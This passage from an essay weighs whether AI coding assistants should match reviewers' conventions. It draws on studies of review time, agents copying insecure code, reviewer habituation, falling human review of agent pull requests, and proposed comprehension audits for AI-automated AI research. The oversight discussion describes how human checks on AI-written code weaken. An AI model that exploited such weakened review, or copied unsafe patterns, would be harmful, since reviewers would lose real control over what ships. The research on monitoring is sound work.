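3. Reviewers don't lose the benefit by missing more defects.
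4. Training produces familiar structure more cheaply than instructions, examples or automatic checks do.

A team can still get matching code in other ways if training turns out to be expensive, but there is much less reason to want matching code if any of the other claims is false.

### Scarce attention and what uses it up

Even people who don't write code to suit reviewers agree that human attention is scarce. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". The team therefore made human review optional and had agents do most of the reviewing. It accepted code that didn't match people's stylistic preferences,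 as long as the code was correct, maintainable and legible to later agents.

When attention is scarce, a team can therefore choose to review less code instead of making code easier to review. But this team still kept the structure familiar by dividing each part of the product into the same layers and using automatic checks to control which layers could depend on which. Its engineers would know roughly where to look even in code they had never read. If the team was right to set the architecture and leave the details to the agents, matching the overseer's conventions may matter more for architecture than for style.

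The claim that familiar structure saves attention has only indirect support, such as the 7% difference in response time for single expressions. One objection is that reviewers spend most of their time on other problems. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to label the ideas in a sample of 3,100. They used the labels to build a causal diagram with 26 factors and 67 relationships. The diagram shows what practitioners believe, and AI may have written some of the posts.

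Practitioners often say that AI-written code is slow to review because nobody can explain the intent behind it. Familiar structure doesn't provide that explanation. The cancelling function could follow every convention in the online shop and still leave a reviewer wondering why customers can cancel only paid orders. Conventions do explain some choices, such as why the query is in a repository, but for many changes a better description might save more time than a more familiar structure.

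### How a missed defect can cancel the saving

Practitioners also believe that polished, idiomatic code makes reviewers less careful. One wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". If so, reviewers of familiar code would save some of their time by reading less closely. However, an assistant that ignores a project's conventions still writes polished code, so its reviewers would be as tempted to skim and would have no familiar pattern to compare the code with.

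Invented figures show how small the margin for error can be. Suppose a team reviews 200 changes a month at 30 minutes each, or 100 hours. If familiar structure saves 10% of this time, the team gains 10 hours. One additional missed defect a month outweighs the gain if finding it, fixing it and cleaning up after it takes more than 10 hours.

More generally, let $t$ be the review time per change in hours, $s$ the share of it that familiar structure saves, $p$ the share of changes with a serious defect, and $C$ the cost of missing one in hours. The saving disappears when the share of defects that reviewers miss rises by

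$$\Delta = \frac{s\,t}{p\,C}.$$

If 5% of the changes have a serious defect, the team reviews ten such changes a month. The break-even points are then:

| Cost of a missed defect | Rise in the miss rate that cancels a 10% saving | Rise that cancels a 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| 40 hours | 2.5 | 5 |
| 200 hours | 0.5 | 1 |

A rise of 2.5 points means one more missed defect every four months. An experiment would need about 5,500 reviews of defective changes in each version of the code to detect a rise from 31% to 33.5%. It would need about 410 to detect the nine-point difference considered earlier. A feasible experiment could therefore show a clear time saving but fail to detect an increase in missed defects large enough to cancel it.

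If familiar structure helped reviewers catch one more 40-hour defect every four months, the total benefit would double.

For code that handles payments or permissions, where $C$ is high, a team could spend some of the saved time on a second reviewer or a checklist. Making the code unfamiliar would be a poor way to keep reviewers alert, because much of their extra attention would go to harmless differences.

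### Whether training is worth the cost

Lopopolo's team taught its agents conventions without retraining the model. When a reviewer's comment revealed a preference, the team added it to the documentation or wrote an automatic check whose error message included instructions for fixing the problem. Changing a rule this way is much easier than retraining a model.

But this only covers preferences that people notice. For a while, the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, though it later automated much of this work. Training could in principle teach a model habits that nobody has described, but it would also teach bad ones.

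Training a model to follow the conventions of whatever code it receives is easier to justify than training it on one project's rules. The general skill could help every project, and the model's developer would pay for the training once, whereas one project's rules can go in an instruction file that takes an afternoon to write. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investor's account of an interview, describes training for professional habits, including matching code style, as no less important than the model's technical ability.

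Models also pick up a lot from examples. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) cites an experiment in which models' code was much closer to a human-written reference when they rewrote that reference than when they wrote from scratch. It is therefore probably best to train the general skill and supply each project's conventions as context. No published study appears to have compared the cost of these methods per hour of review saved.

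### The reviewer, the team and later maintainers

Code that matches a reviewer's own conventions should be the easiest for that person to review, because structural familiarity depends on the reader. But other people will have to read the code later. Google's C++ style guide says to optimise for the average engineer who reads the code, rather than for its author. One reviewer's preferences can't carry much weight at Google, where, according to its *Style Guides and Rules*, more than 30,000 engineers submit about 60,000 changes a day to a codebase that will probably last for decades.

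If the assistant matched individual reviewers, it would also mix styles within a file when two of them took turns on it. The study of JavaScript projects linked mixed styles to less completed work, so the team's conventions are a better default for the code itself.

An assistant can still adapt the parts of a pull request that don't end up in the program, such as the description, while keeping the code the same for every reviewer. For the contractor on the first day, the description could explain what `get_or_404` does and why the function calls `require_owner`. Someone who has worked on the shop for ten years would need only a sentence about the new business rule.

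Later maintainers may need more explicit code than the current team does. A team may understand an abbreviation that a new employee would have to ask about, so an assistant should prefer the full word if the team has no strong rule. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* suggests that when an expert leaves, the people who keep changing an important system should have about two months to show that they understand it. This would probably be easier if the code followed shared conventions instead of the expert's own.

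### Conventions an assistant should not copy

Matching is harmful when the existing code is unsafe. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In each pair, an agent had to fill in the same missing piece of code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was safer in one version than in the other. For example, the similar code might include a check that stops the program from reading past the end of a block of memory in only the safer version.

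All five models wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A solution counted as secure if the project built and a known attack failed, so these figures don't show whether the code did everything it should.

In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need for the task. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 points on average, compared with having no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Telling agents to follow the existing structure and style made both effects stronger. For the model GLM 5.3, this instruction doubled the drop caused by insecure neighbours, from 4.5 to 9 points.

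Warning agents not to copy bugs did not reliably solve the problem. Compared with no instruction, the warning removed the harm for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents given the warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warned agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, rather than rejecting only the unsafe parts.

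Yet when Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code from the C and C++ tasks, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choice, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. This is a good reason to have an assistant check its work for safety after writing it, and to put safety ahead of consistency.

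Suppose the shop's older functions had no ownership check. An assistant that adds one should explain the difference in the pull request:

```
cancel() calls require_owner(). The older functions in this file that
change orders do not. Without the check, any customer could cancel
someone else's order. The older functions probably need it too, but
this change leaves them alone.
```

Without this note, the reviewer might ask the assistant to remove the extra line for consistency. The note also draws attention to the unsafe older functions, which the team can fix in a separate pull request.

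Assistants have more discretion when their overseer's conventions are outdated or inconsistent. Google's guide calls consistency "a good tie breaker when there is no clear technical argument", and says it matters most within a file or a closely related set of interfaces. It also says that developers should not usually use consistency to justify an old style without considering the benefits of a newer one.

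If the team has already begun to replace an old pattern, the assistant should use the new one. If it hasn't, the assistant should normally follow the old pattern and propose the replacement separately, because a project might end up with several competing styles if each assistant introduces its own improvement. Where a project has no consistent convention, the assistant can follow the file it is editing. It should explain only departures that affect behaviour or set a precedent, because reviewers will stop reading the explanations if every small choice comes with one.

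### One AI style for every project

Alternatively, assistants could write in one uniform style, which reviewers would learn once and recognise in every project. This would avoid the work of adapting to each team and help people who often move between projects.

Models may already be close to having such a style. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) found that 66% to 90% of code samples from five models differed in style from the human-written version. Tamura and Tsugawa cite research that found models' styles were fairly similar to one another but differed systematically from people's. Those models are now old, and newer ones may adapt better.

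If reviewers learn an AI style through exposure, they should become faster at reviewing code in that style without missing more defects. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% across the full range of reviewing experience. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise.

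Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers got used to approving agents' code and inspected it less. They note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But the same pattern would appear if the code had improved, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on and more reason to approve. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, missed defects or active review time, so they can't tell whether the reviewers were learning or becoming careless.

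A uniform style also can't cover everything a reviewer needs to recognise. It could specify how to format names and arrange a loop, but not that this shop has a function called `require_owner` or that only its repositories may query the database. It would work best for choices that don't depend on the project, and an automatic formatter can already make many of those.

### When assistants have written most of the codebase

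The conventions that people know are also changing. Tamura and Tsugawa compared names in public GitHub repositories created between 2015 and 2025. For Python, the average difference in naming style between repositories fell by 19.7% from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Naming in other languages also became more uniform recently, though at different times.

Repositories whose commit messages mentioned AI tools used longer names in their code. In Python, their function names averaged 16 characters, compared with 13.7 in other repositories. They also used their language's common naming style more often, such as underscores in Python and camelCase in Java, instead of sharing one style across languages. Local differences also persisted. In five of the six languages, repositories were more similar if their owners were closer in GitHub's network of collaborators.

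These are correlations, and a commit message that mentions an AI tool doesn't show that the tool wrote the code. An earlier study, *code_transformed* (2025), suggests that models may be gradually changing how people write code, for instance by making single-letter names less common. But some of the code in recent repositories presumably came from AI, so changes in the code may not reflect changes in people's habits.

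Once assistants write most of a project, code that matches the codebase may no longer match the overseer's conventions. A new change could resemble thousands of lines that no person has read. Lopopolo found that agents copied uneven and poor patterns in the repository, which made it drift over time. A team could limit this by choosing a small set of files that its members have read and agreed on, and telling assistants to follow those instead of the most common patterns. People would have to keep reading and updating these files, or they would become unfamiliar too.

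### Whether people still need to read the code

If people stop reading code, there is little reason to make it familiar to them. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people should already have stopped reviewing most changes. In this view, agents can find defects, enforce style and explain code more cheaply than people can, while human review can't keep up with the volume of AI-written code and tends to become a formality because careful checking takes too much effort. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible.

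The argument about volume is strong, and the company that moved much of its reviewing to AI saw no sudden drop in quality. The evidence that human review is worthless is much weaker. Monperrus presents no new data on what reviewers miss, and the maintainers in METR's study objected to many AI solutions that had passed automated tests. Monperrus also says, citing Sadowski and colleagues, that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their time reviewing, but the median in the cited study is 2.6 hours a week, or about 6.5% of a 40-hour week.

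The experiment by Sun and colleagues supports both sides. A separate review by the same model could catch many of the vulnerabilities it had copied, but would still miss about 30% of them. Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and recommends several independent agents, possibly using different models.

Tests and proofs shift some of the human work from reviewing code to reviewing tests and specifications. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) argues that people need to review AI-generated tests as well, because the tests may cover little of what matters. An assistant that omits the ownership check may also omit the test for it. A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so people also have to check the specification. Familiar names and structure could help people read tests and specifications too.

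*Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo's article, recommends using automation to direct human input to where it matters most. If people read only the riskiest changes, each review would matter more, but reviewers would know less of the surrounding code. For matching to help, people would also have to read enough routine code to stay familiar with the project's conventions.

### Auditing what people understand

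*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) argues that approval means little if the approver doesn't understand the work. The paper concerns companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI, where mistakes could be especially serious. It argues that AI review should not replace human understanding until there is strong evidence that AI systems can supervise this work safely.

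The paper proposes that independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. If they can't explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until they can. Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If teams failed to understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

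To show that human attention is declining, the paper analyses merged pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. The share with a human review stayed near 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more active contributors. For accounts that submit very many pull requests, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

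The number of human comments per thousand lines fell much more, to between 0.36 and 0.46 times its earlier level. But the median regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code. If the reviewed code grew at the same rate, the total number of comments would have been between $2.83 \times 0.36 \approx 1.0$ and $2.83 \times 0.46 \approx 1.3$ times its earlier level. This rough estimate combines figures for different groups, but it suggests that reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, on nearly three times as much code. This is better evidence that attention is scarce than that reviewers stopped caring.

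In other data, human review became more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. However, in an average project, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the pull request's own author, compared with 21.5% of people's. Whether oversight improved depends partly on whether the developer who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer.

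One of the paper's fictional examples shows why familiar structure is not enough. A team correctly explains the architecture of its testing system but wrongly says that the system excludes unfinished runs from its rankings. The code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team made this mistake even though people had reviewed every pull request.

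Practitioners in the synthesis by Agarwal and colleagues similarly worry that concentrating on intent and architecture can leave people not understanding the details, even when they review carefully. They also expect shallow reviews to make later reviews harder, because people gradually lose their knowledge of the code.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company, so their cost and reliability are unknown. But the same method could test the case for matching. Reviewers could review either a conventional or an unconventional version of a change, then explain without AI help what it does and how it could fail. If those who saw the conventional version finished sooner and explained it just as well, matching would have saved time without reducing their understanding.
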